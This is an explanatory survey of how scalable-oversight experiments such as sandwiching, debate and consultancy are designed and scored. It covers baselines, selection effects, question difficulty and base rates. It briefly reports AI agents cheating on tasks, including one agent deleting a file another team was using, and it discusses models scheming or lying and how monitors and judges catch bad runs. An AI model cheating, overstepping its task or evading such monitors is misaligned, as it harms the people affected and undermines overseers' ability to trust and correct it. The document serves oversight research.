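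The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then a different 100 alone. The assistant had the story but not the question, so people had to decide what to ask it. Participants saw the correct answer after each question. Because the assisted questions came first, anything people learned during the task would have made the assistant look less useful.

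The table gives accuracy, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap, in points, between confidence in the answers and how often they were right.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% (6) | 48.6% (17) |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% (10) | 50.0% (15) |
| Model alone | 57.2% (6) | 59.2% (7) |
| Model shown five solved examples | 61.9% (4) | Not tested |
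| Model, best of 20 reasoned answers | 65.6% (16) | 66.9% (17) |
| One person with the model | 75.4% (12) | 76.8% (7) |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% (18) | 86.0% (11) |
| Specialists or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

An individual gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The two conditions used different questions, so an easier sample could explain part of each gain. But even if each set of 100 questions counted as only 100 independent judgments, the gains would still be 2.8 and 4.3 standard errors from zero. The 90% figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, so it is less reliable than it looks.

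Five people took part in each task, but all the human results come from four. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group for scoring far higher than the others without help (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both had also beaten the model's best result. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

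Bowman and colleagues excluded the two participants because sandwiching assumes people who lack something the model can provide. This is a fair reason, since a person who scores 89% under the time limit, when untimed readers reach 93.5%, has almost no room to improve. But they also admit to "a real but unavoidable selection effect", because removing such people makes it harder to see cases in which the assistant fails to help. If the assistant had not changed these two people's scores, including them would have cut the average gain from 18 to 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to 23 on QuALITY, so it would still have looked useful.

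The selection effect in the 2022 trial was easier to avoid than the paper suggests. An experimenter can give candidates a short unassisted test on separate questions, set a maximum score in advance and recruit only people below it. The result then applies to a clearly defined group, such as people who score under 70% without assistance. In the 2022 trial, nobody could have identified the two high scorers until all the assisted answers had been collected.

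Khan and colleagues started with 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They deliberately did not use the answer key, to avoid selecting judges for having been right. Judges who agree with others are probably more accurate too, so the results still describe fairly capable judges.

### Regression to the mean

Selecting people or questions by their scores creates a further problem because every score is partly luck. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time. Researchers who recruited them for another study should expect a lower score, even if the judges' skill had not changed.

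Suppose that every judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question in a pool, so that no question is harder than any other. An experimenter tries each question on five pilot judges and keeps those that at most two got right:

| Pilot judges who were right | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One | 7.7% |
| Two | 23.0% |

The experimenter keeps 32% of the questions. On these, an average of 1.69 of the five pilot judges were right, an accuracy of 34%. If new judges answer the same questions, they score 60%, because all the original questions were equally difficult. If the new judges read a useless debate first, it would appear to have raised accuracy by 26 points.

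In a real pool, some questions are harder than others, and the filter partly works. Suppose judges have a 40% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and an 80% chance on the rest. The same rule keeps mostly hard questions, and accuracy on the kept questions is 29% in the pilot and 43% on a retest. The filter has usefully lowered true accuracy from 60% to 43%, but anyone who took the pilot score as the baseline would still wrongly attribute a 14-point gain to the protocol.

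The remedy is a control group of new judges who answer the selected questions without help while others answer them with help. The new judges' scores are free of the chance errors that affected which questions were selected. Running both groups at once, with random assignment, also guards against changes in who is available or how practised they are. Khan and colleagues collected new unassisted judgments instead of using the dataset's 45-second scores, but not at the same time or on the same questions as the assisted ones.

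Estimating the upper bound also requires people who had no part in choosing the questions. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority of its readers and writer agreed on an answer, so the original majority matched the key every time. When they brought in new readers, the majority matched it 93.5% of the time. A similar effect may explain why trackers report different specialist accuracy on GPQA Diamond. labindex gives 81.3% for the validators, and insidejob gives 69.7% for PhD-level experts, who may have had no part in choosing the questions.

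Regression to the mean affects models as well. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rejected any question that a leading model could answer at the time. The models used for filtering had therefore failed every question that remained, sometimes through bad luck. This is partly why their first published scores were low.

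### Why hard questions have more wrong answers

A good judge can be marked wrong because a question is difficult or because the answer key is wrong, and filtering by difficulty does not separate the two cases. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. A model answers 85% of the other 950 correctly and is marked wrong on all 50 questions with a wrong key. If an experimenter keeps only the questions the model was marked wrong on, about 143 difficult questions and those 50 remain, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 26%. A judge who knew every true answer would score 74% on this set.

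With a better model, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of the failures. If the model answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, key errors would account for just over half of its failures.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) took 319 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They deliberately chose four in five of them from those that a version of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians then answered each question without seeing the answer key. They could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, or 30%, neither clinician chose the official answer.

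Some of these answers may be correct. Some questions may have been too hard for the clinicians, and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, while the exam follows American practice. Recchia and colleagues set all 97 aside as unreliable. They also had new specialists check GPQA Diamond, whose questions had been selected much more carefully, and marked only seven of the 198 as unreliable.

QuALITY shows a milder version of the same pattern, with individual readers rating 7.2% of hard questions as ambiguous or unanswerable, compared with 4.9% of easy ones. Its filter limits the number of flawed questions by requiring that careful readers agree on the answer, as well as that hurried readers find the question difficult. A filter based only on a model's failures has no such check. Even so, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment doubted about 13% of the official answers to questions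 that had passed QuALITY's filter.

At the frontier of a field, there may be no agreed answer to check against. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that specialists can disagree about the hardest questions, and that establishing a defensible answer then takes deliberation among several of them. This is expensive, but an experimenter needs it only for the questions that pass the filter. Reporting results with and without the questions whose answers remain doubtful is also useful.

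People can exploit a filter if they know about it. Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on the last 170 medical questions. One clinician's agreement with the answer key then rose from 46% to 58%, although the others, who worked on different shares of the questions, showed no significant change. A judge in a debate experiment might likewise learn to distrust whichever answer looks obvious, and improve without help from the experts.

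### How hard the questions should be

The test theorist Frederic Lord showed in 1952 that multiple-choice questions are most informative when test-takers' accuracy is somewhat above the midpoint between chance and 100%. That midpoint is 75% for questions with two options and 62.5% for questions with four.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a later model, in which judges again either know the answer or guess. The probability of knowing it, L, rises with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve. If a guess is right with probability c, accuracy is P = c + (1 − c)L. A question is informative if a small rise in ability changes accuracy a lot compared with the noise, so information is the square of the slope divided by P(1 − P). For this curve, that works out as:

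information = (1 − c) × L² × (1 − L) / P

When the judge knows nothing, L and the information are both zero. Information peaks at an accuracy of about 81% with two options and about 68% with four. At the two-option peak, one question gives about as much information as 11 questions at 55%. Lucky guesses push the peak above the midpoint between chance and perfect accuracy, because they add noise mainly where judges know little.

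Lord's rule seems to contradict the earlier finding that experimenters should start judges near chance, but the two rest on different assumptions about how help works. Lord's rule applies when help acts like extra ability, so a judge who finds a question far too hard gains little from it. The earlier finding applies when help removes a fixed share of errors, however hard the question. The table shows how many judgments per group a study with two-option questions needs under each assumption.

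| Unassisted accuracy | Help multiplies the odds of knowing the answer by 2.7 | Help removes half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 870 | 65 |
| 75% | 180 | 150 |
| 90% | 305 | 430 |

When the judge can't see the story, the right-hand column probably applies, because the decisive quotation helps a judge who had no idea of the answer at least as much as one who had a hunch. When judges lack skill rather than information, the middle column is more plausible, since they have to follow an argument before they can benefit from it. An experimenter who doesn't know which applies can reasonably start near 75%, which works fairly well under either assumption. If the judges differ widely in ability, the questions should vary in difficulty too, because no single level suits every judge.

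Experimenters can also check questions one at a time. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, correlates models' scores on each problem with their scores on all the others. The correlation was positive for 73% of the 177 problems on which six models' scores differed, with a median of 0.36. Six models are too few to show that any one problem is flawed, but if stronger solvers tend to get a question wrong, its reference answer is worth checking.

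### How tasks wear out and how to regain room

MMLU has become too easy for models since Bowman and colleagues used it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models now exceed 90% on MMLU. That matches the estimate for specialists, so MMLU no longer meets the sandwiching requirement that specialists outperform the model. A participant today would do best by copying the model's answer.

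Harder questions restore the differences between models for a while. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials-science test but were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat*. Another option is to select questions on which the current models disagree, so that the selection changes as the models do. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* applied a "natural disagreement filter" to GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a broader set of graduate-level questions, which left 620 cases for two pairs of expert models. When two experts disagree, at least one is wrong, so the judge has something to decide. However, experts also disagree about ambiguous questions, so the filter will keep those too.

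*FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with notes on where or what the errors are. The subjects include medicine, science and mathematics, programming, and the constructed language Lojban. Experimenters can use these notes to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real mistake. A judge who guesses will reject half of the flawed solutions but will seldom name the right error, so the score expected from guessing is much lower on this stricter test.

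It has not stayed ahead of the models for long. In the 2025 version, Lojban was the one dataset on which every model fell well short of human experts. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) republished *FindTheFlaws* with newer models, OpenAI's o3 had caught up there too:

| Finding the specific error | Best model | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 77% | 60% |
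| Law | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |

The low expert figures suggest that specialists often describe the same flaw differently, so the upper bound is hard to determine. Recchia and colleagues point out that the datasets remain useful for weaker judges, including non-experts. But they expect protocols that work on unsaturated tasks to be more likely to carry over to future models.

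Stricter scoring can also create headroom on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find simple, in families of four close variants. They based each family on a question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts. This is a weak filter, since a question that every model gets right 98% of the time has a one in three chance of passing it. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86%, and the models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

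The range of scores among the best models thus grew from 2 points to 12. Noise also grew, because there are only 136 families. The standard error of a score near 86% is about 3 points, compared with 0.7 for a score of 97% on 544 independent questions. Sensitivity therefore improved, but by less than the range grew.

A debate experiment could use the method by counting a model judge as correct only if it reaches the right verdict with the debaters in either order and on several transcripts. This would detect the small models in Carro and colleagues' study whose verdicts depended on who spoke first. Errors in the answer key would also have a larger effect on scores. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, about 8% of families of four contain at least one wrong answer, and a judge who always knew the truth would fail all of those families.

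## Choosing the comparison condition and the share of wrong answers

A protocol's headroom depends on the score it has to beat as well as on the choice of questions. Most debate experiments have compared debate with the judge alone or with some form of consultancy. Another option takes less work because it needs no judge, and the experimenter accepts whatever the expert model answers.

### Four scores to beat

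Suppose an expert model is right on 75% of a set of two-option questions. Judges score 55% alone and 72% after a debate. In consultancy, they accept 90% of arguments, whether the argument is for the right answer or the wrong one. They therefore score 50% in the usual assigned version. In open consultancy they score 70%, because they accept 90% of the expert's right answers and reject 10% of its wrong ones.

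| Comparison condition | Accuracy (invented) | Headroom if the upper bound is 100% | Debate's advantage at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55% | 45 points | +17 |
| Assigned consultancy | 50% | 50 points | +22 |
| Open consultancy | 70% | 30 points | +2 |
| Accepting the expert's answer | 75% | 25 points | −3 |

A researcher could truthfully report this result as a large gain, a negligible gain or a loss. The first row shows whether the help is worth having for someone who would otherwise work unaided. The last row shows whether adding the judge improves on the model alone, and here it makes the result worse.

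For example, suppose that in every 100 questions the judges reject 12 of the expert's 75 right answers and 9 of its 25 wrong ones. They reject a much larger share of the wrong answers (36%) than of the right ones (16%), but because there are three times as many right answers, they still reject more right answers than wrong ones. To beat deference, they would have to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. If the expert were right 95% of the time, they would have to reject wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate.

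If the expert were wrong on half the questions, judges with the same rejection rates would score 60% and deference would score 50%. The change in the share of wrong answers alone would put judges 10 points ahead of deference instead of 3 points behind.

### Why experimenters make the expert wrong half the time

Assigning the wrong answer half the time lowers the comparison score, since a judge who trusts every consultant can get only 50%. It also lets a study detect smaller differences between protocols on wrong answers. With 200 judgments per group and an expert that is right 75% of the time, only 50 judgments per group concern wrong answers. If judges catch about 40% of those, the smallest detectable difference between two protocols on wrong answers is about 27 points. An even split provides 100 such judgments and reduces that difference to about 19 points. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues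 (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the even split gives a study equal power to compare protocols when the expert is right and when it is wrong.

Kenton and colleagues call assigned consultancy a likely weak baseline because almost anything would beat such a consultant. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the usual result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They consider that worth knowing, but of little use for finding the best protocol.

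In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the expert choose which answer to defend, instead of assigning one, and training it to be as convincing as possible. Roger argues that this works whenever the truth is easier to defend, even if the expert might be scheming. Suppose a judge would accept the expert's best argument for the right answer 60% of the time and its best argument for the wrong one 55% of the time. Assigned consultancy then yields an accuracy of 52.5%, the average of 60% when the expert is assigned the right answer and 45% when it is assigned the wrong one. An expert that knows those figures and aims to be believed will always choose the right answer, so taking its choice as the final answer yields 100% accuracy.

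If the wrong answer is instead the easier one to defend, by the same 5 points, assigned consultancy falls only to 47.5%, while open consultancy falls to zero. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI. A commenter on the post, writing from the perspective of scalable oversight, doubts that the truth is easier to defend when a non-expert hears only one side. A model could write plausible proofs that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In debate the judge compares the two proofs, and this comparison may expose the false one.

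Kenton and colleagues tested a weaker version of open consultancy, in which the consultant isn't trained to be persuasive. They kept only the assigned consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have given if asked directly. They compared these with an "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. Debate had a clear lead over assigned consultancy, but that lead disappeared in this comparison. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the judge that did best with debate was about equally accurate under both protocols, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

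Splitting the results by whether the expert was right changes the comparison between consultancy and debate. Judges were about as convinced by consultants who had chosen the wrong answer as by those who had chosen the right one. In open debate, they rejected far more of the expert's wrong answers than in consultancy, but also somewhat more of its right ones. Because the expert was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, the small loss on right answers could outweigh the large gain on wrong ones. Consultancy was at least as good for getting correct answers today, but debate was better for not training a model to repeat its mistakes.

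That concern is also the main argument for assigned consultancy, which imitates a worst case of training on human ratings. Current models usually try to answer correctly, and an experiment that relies on this is weak evidence about a model that no longer tries to. Assigned consultancy is therefore a reasonable test of whether judges can resist a bad expert, but a poor substitute for what people would do without debate, which is to ask the model and mostly believe its answer.

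In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues reported gains over open consultancy a year later, but their judges were models.

### Scoring the expert's incentive

Both forms of consultancy build in an assumption about how often the expert argues for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues try to avoid this assumption by measuring how much an expert gains from telling the truth. They begin with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert chooses an answer and the judge always accepts it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose correctly over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most protocols that rely on a weak judge's decisions, even though it involves no oversight.

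Their alternative is the agent score difference. An agent, meaning the expert, argues for the true answer and the judge gives that answer a probability p_true. In a separate run the agent argues for the false answer and the judge gives the false answer a probability p_false. Then:

agent score difference = ln p_true − ln p_false

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is 0.29. A positive value means that the agent does better by telling the truth, zero means that it does equally well either way, and a negative value means that it does better by lying. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. They do add up to 1 in a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript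 whichever debater counts as the agent. In that case the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

The logarithm gives odd results when judges assign very low probabilities to both the truth and the lie. A judge who gives the truth 2% and the lie 1% produces a difference of 0.69, more than twice as much as in the first example. To avoid infinite values, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score in their experiments. Their formula simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. Applied to the invented figures above, with the judges' choices treated as probabilities, it gives 0.88 for debate, 0.20 for the judge alone and zero for both consultancy and deference. Deference had the highest accuracy, but it gives the expert no reason to be honest.

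In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the largest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than the judge working alone, perhaps because a consultant in conversation with a weak judge could persuade it of wrong answers. Some experts had a calculator that the judge lacked.

The measure relies on lies from models instructed to lie. If these models lie less skilfully than a model trained to deceive would, the measure will overstate the reward for honesty. It also doesn't show how accurate the final answers would be, so an experimenter who also cares about accuracy needs to report it separately.

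### Competing with a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues compared their judges' scores with the score a judge would get by always deferring to the model. The judges knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 judges recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The researchers had recorded the model's answers beforehand and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each judge's four. Judges gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

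Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so a comparison with the judge alone would have shown a large success. But anyone who copied the model's recorded answers would have scored 75%, significantly more than the participants (p = 0.007).

According to the published counts, participants gave 768 answers, and the model's recorded answer was wrong on 192 of them. Participants overcame the model's error in 72 of those cases, or 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, or 18%. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely to match the model's accuracy.

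Even the 72 successes overstate how well people oversaw the model. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant clicked the wrong option by mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, in which people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

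Reading arguments for both answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. But an exploratory analysis found higher accuracy with the arguments when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Both results can hold because only about 96 of each group's 384 judgments were on questions the model had got wrong. With so few judgments, a p-value that small implies a gap of more than 20 points on those questions. That gap adds only about 5 or 6 points to overall accuracy, and the study could reliably detect only overall differences of about 9 points or more. Reporting overall accuracy alone would have missed the benefit that matters most for oversight.

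The high share of right answers also affected confidence scores. The group that didn't read both arguments had the better Brier score, 0.329 compared with 0.376. Those participants trusted the model more, and trusting it confidently improves the score when the model is right three times in four. On a set of questions where the model was wrong half the time, the same confidence would have made their score worse.

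The second study gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, everyone read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

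The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without (p = 0.19). The spread of individual scores implies a 95% interval of about −3 to +1 points for the list's effect, so the result rules out all but a very small benefit. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so the study is weak evidence about research guidance in general, although it tests this list fairly.

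Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer and averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Among those who saw the answer but had no list, the standard deviation was 4 points, as one would expect if most of them ended up agreeing with the model, because anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%. The two best of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. With only ten people, the group's average could easily be 8 points too high or too low.

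People in both main groups also became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who verifies them may come to trust the conclusion. In the second wave of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

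The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), treats the first study as a preliminary experiment. It also stresses that the null results concern two simple protocols and provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly. Neither study tested multi-round debate.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

These results seem to conflict with the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts to find out why. On the exam questions from MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. An unpublished repeat with a stronger model showed the same pattern more strongly, with 3.6 messages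 for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This rule can score higher than either the participant or the model alone, without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to do better.

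People alone and the model alone each scored 57.2% on these four-option questions. If people either knew an answer or guessed, they knew 43% of the answers. Someone who followed the rule, answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, would score roughly 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Bowman and colleagues observed 75.4%.

The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions the person knows and questions the person doesn't, but hard questions tend to be hard for both the model and the person. The transcripts are also inconclusive, because people may talk longer about questions they find difficult and get more of them wrong. Still, the rule is simple enough that any study of this kind should check whether it accounts for the gain.

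It fits the reading task less well. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy in that task, and they argue that the rule would have been little use to people who had no time to read the story. The same calculation predicts 72% for the task, about 5 points less than the participants scored.

If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability d, the rule beats the model by k × (1 − d). If k is 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points when the model scores 57% but only 2 when it scores 95%. There is no gain if the model correctly answers every question the person can. A protocol that depends on combining human and model answers in this way would therefore look promising in early experiments but lose its advantage as models improved. Recchia and colleagues chose specialised topics for their studies so that participants would have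 little private knowledge to contribute.

### When almost every output is good

The better the model, the harder it is to beat the policy of approving everything. This already matters for AI agents, which may cheat on their tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, listed average cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. In one case, an agent supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

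Suppose a judge must approve or reject each run. The hit rate is the share of bad runs the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good runs the judge rejects. The table shows results for a fairly capable judge, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, across the range of cheating rates.

| Share of bad runs | Approving everything | Accuracy of this judge | Share of rejected runs that are bad |
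|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 99.2% | 94.9% | 11% |
| 8.0% | 92.0% | 93.8% | 58% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 91.3% | 84% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 62.8% | 37.2% | 85.6% | 96% |

With a cheating rate of 0.8%, a judge who catches four out of five cheats scores 4 points less than no judge. Even a perfect judge would gain only 0.8 points. This ceiling effect comes from the rarity of cheating, so harder tasks won't necessarily remove it. It can occur even when the judge finds each cheat very hard to spot.

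Accuracy is the wrong measure here because it counts a false alarm and a missed cheat as equally bad, and good runs far outnumber bad ones. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately solves this. Both are needed because a judge who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Experimenters who want a single number can average the hit rate with the share of good runs approved. This average, called balanced accuracy, is 87.5% for the judge in every row of the table and 50% for anyone who approves everything.

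Another option is macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues used. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for bad outputs and one for good. The F1 score for bad outputs combines the share of bad outputs the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. The score for good outputs does the same with approvals. A judge that approves everything scores about 50% at a cheating rate of 0.8%, so it no longer looks nearly perfect. However, macro-F1 still depends on how common bad runs are. The judge in the table scores 87% when half the runs are bad and 59% when 0.8% are, because most of its rejections are then mistakes. Macro-F1 scores are therefore comparable only when the samples contain similar shares of bad outputs.

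Even with a better measure, an experiment needs enough bad runs. Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 80% takes about 80 bad runs per group. To obtain them, an experimenter would have to show each group about 9,800 runs at a cheating rate of 0.8%, about 980 at 8%, and about 160 with an even split. If the cheating rate is 0.8%, adding known bad outputs to reach an even split, which is called enrichment, therefore reduces the number of runs each group must judge by more than 98%.

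Kenton and colleagues found that judges were better at resisting a consultant who had been told to defend a wrong answer than one who had chosen it. Their explanation is that a model's own mistakes fall on harder questions, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers regardless of difficulty. Adding assigned or planted errors to a sample may therefore make judges look better than they are. Collecting genuine errors avoids this problem, but someone has to find them first, and the ones nobody found are probably the most important to include.

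Gray Swan's scenarios are a selected set, so the cheating rates in them do not measure how often these agents cheat in everyday use. An experimenter could get many examples of genuine cheating from runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a model that cheats in most of its runs may do so more crudely than one that cheats in 0.8% of them.

### People miss more when there is less to find

Research on visual search suggests that judges behave differently when errors are rare. The hit and false-alarm rates measured in an enriched experiment may therefore not hold at the real error rate, although the calculation in the table above assumes that they do.

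In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task loosely modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect.

It also occurs among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. Radiologists reading the same set by itself missed 12%.

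Wolfe and colleagues concluded in a 2007 follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, that when targets are rare, people mostly become less willing to report a target, not less able to see one, so misses rise and false alarms fall. In the standard model of this trade-off, the judge sees a noisy signal of how bad an output is and rejects anything above a threshold. Suppose a judge starts with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, then raises the threshold until false alarms fall to 1%. The judge will catch only 56% of bad outputs, despite being just as able to tell good from bad. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, overall accuracy would rise from 94.9% to 98.7%, even though the judge misses more than twice as many cheats.

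Some of the effect may come from haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last response, and the extra misses largely disappeared. Their participants had often seen the target but had already pressed the button for "nothing there" out of habit. A judge who spends 20 minutes on an argument is less likely to make that kind of slip. None of these experiments involved judging arguments, so the strength of the prevalence effect in debate or consultancy is unknown.

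Experimenters can test whether judges relax when errors are rare by giving some judges an enriched sample and others a sample with far fewer errors, then comparing hit rates. The second group needs many more judgments, but a drop from 50% to 10% wrong answers would be enough for this test. Judges' beliefs about the error rate may matter as much as the rate itself, so the instructions should be the same in both groups or differ deliberately.

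Enriched samples are more realistic if people will review only suspicious outputs. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones. If 0.8% of all runs involve cheating, about one in eight flagged runs would be bad, compared with one in 125 overall. One commenter on Roger's post made a similar suggestion for judges who stop paying attention once a model becomes trustworthy. Having them review mostly likely errors would bring the share of wrong answers they see back towards half.

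## Do tasks chosen for measurable differences represent real oversight problems?

Hiding a story or planting known errors makes differences between protocols easier to measure, but it also makes a test less like the work people will need to oversee. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, criticises earlier experiments for relying on "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". A protocol may succeed on such tasks because of their artificial parts.

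### Why experimenters use imitations

The questions that worry people most have no known answers to score a judge against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new AI model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Nobody can safely find out by releasing the model and watching, so researchers have to combine indirect evidence, which people may misjudge without noticing.

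Even so, Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on tasks with known answers. They suggest work that specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard, as in Cotra's sandwiching, or research completed after a model's training data cut-off. The outcome of that research isn't in the training data, but the experimenter can look it up. Each new model has a later cut-off, so some results that were usable with earlier models no longer are. More results are usable with older models, but those models are weaker experts.

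The restrictions on the judge are an analogy for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors do. A judge who hasn't read a story must decide from evidence picked by experts who want to win, and the supervisors will be in much the same position. The analogy works well for the choice of evidence but less well for reasoning.

Tasks that imitate real oversight problems also let researchers discard bad methods with little effort. If a protocol can't help with a short question that has a clean answer, there is little reason to expect it to help with a year of research. But a failure may come from the task rather than the method, as probably happened in the first debates about long stories and on the programming benchmark with faulty tests. A method that breaks large problems into parts may also fail to help with a two-line question because the question is too small to divide.

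### What short questions leave out

Judges in the hidden-text experiments relied mainly on quotations, so the debates may have rewarded search more than reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found, relatedly, that stronger debaters made judges more accurate on tasks with a hidden article. On text tasks where the judge saw everything, debaters differed less in persuasiveness and judge accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters who hold information the judges cannot get elsewhere.

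One defense of these tasks is that a debate about a large problem is meant to end in a small check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a complex change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, the author traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the program. Checking a quotation in a reading task resembles this last step, but the expert gets there in one move, so the results provide little evidence about whether the narrowing works.

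Judges can also overcome a missing document more easily than a missing concept. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) points out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Concepts and experience may keep the expert's reasoning short, and an argument that doesn't rely on them may be enormous. The best way to address this problem is to use judges who see all the material but lack the expertise, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. Such experiments have given more mixed results than those that hide text from the judge.

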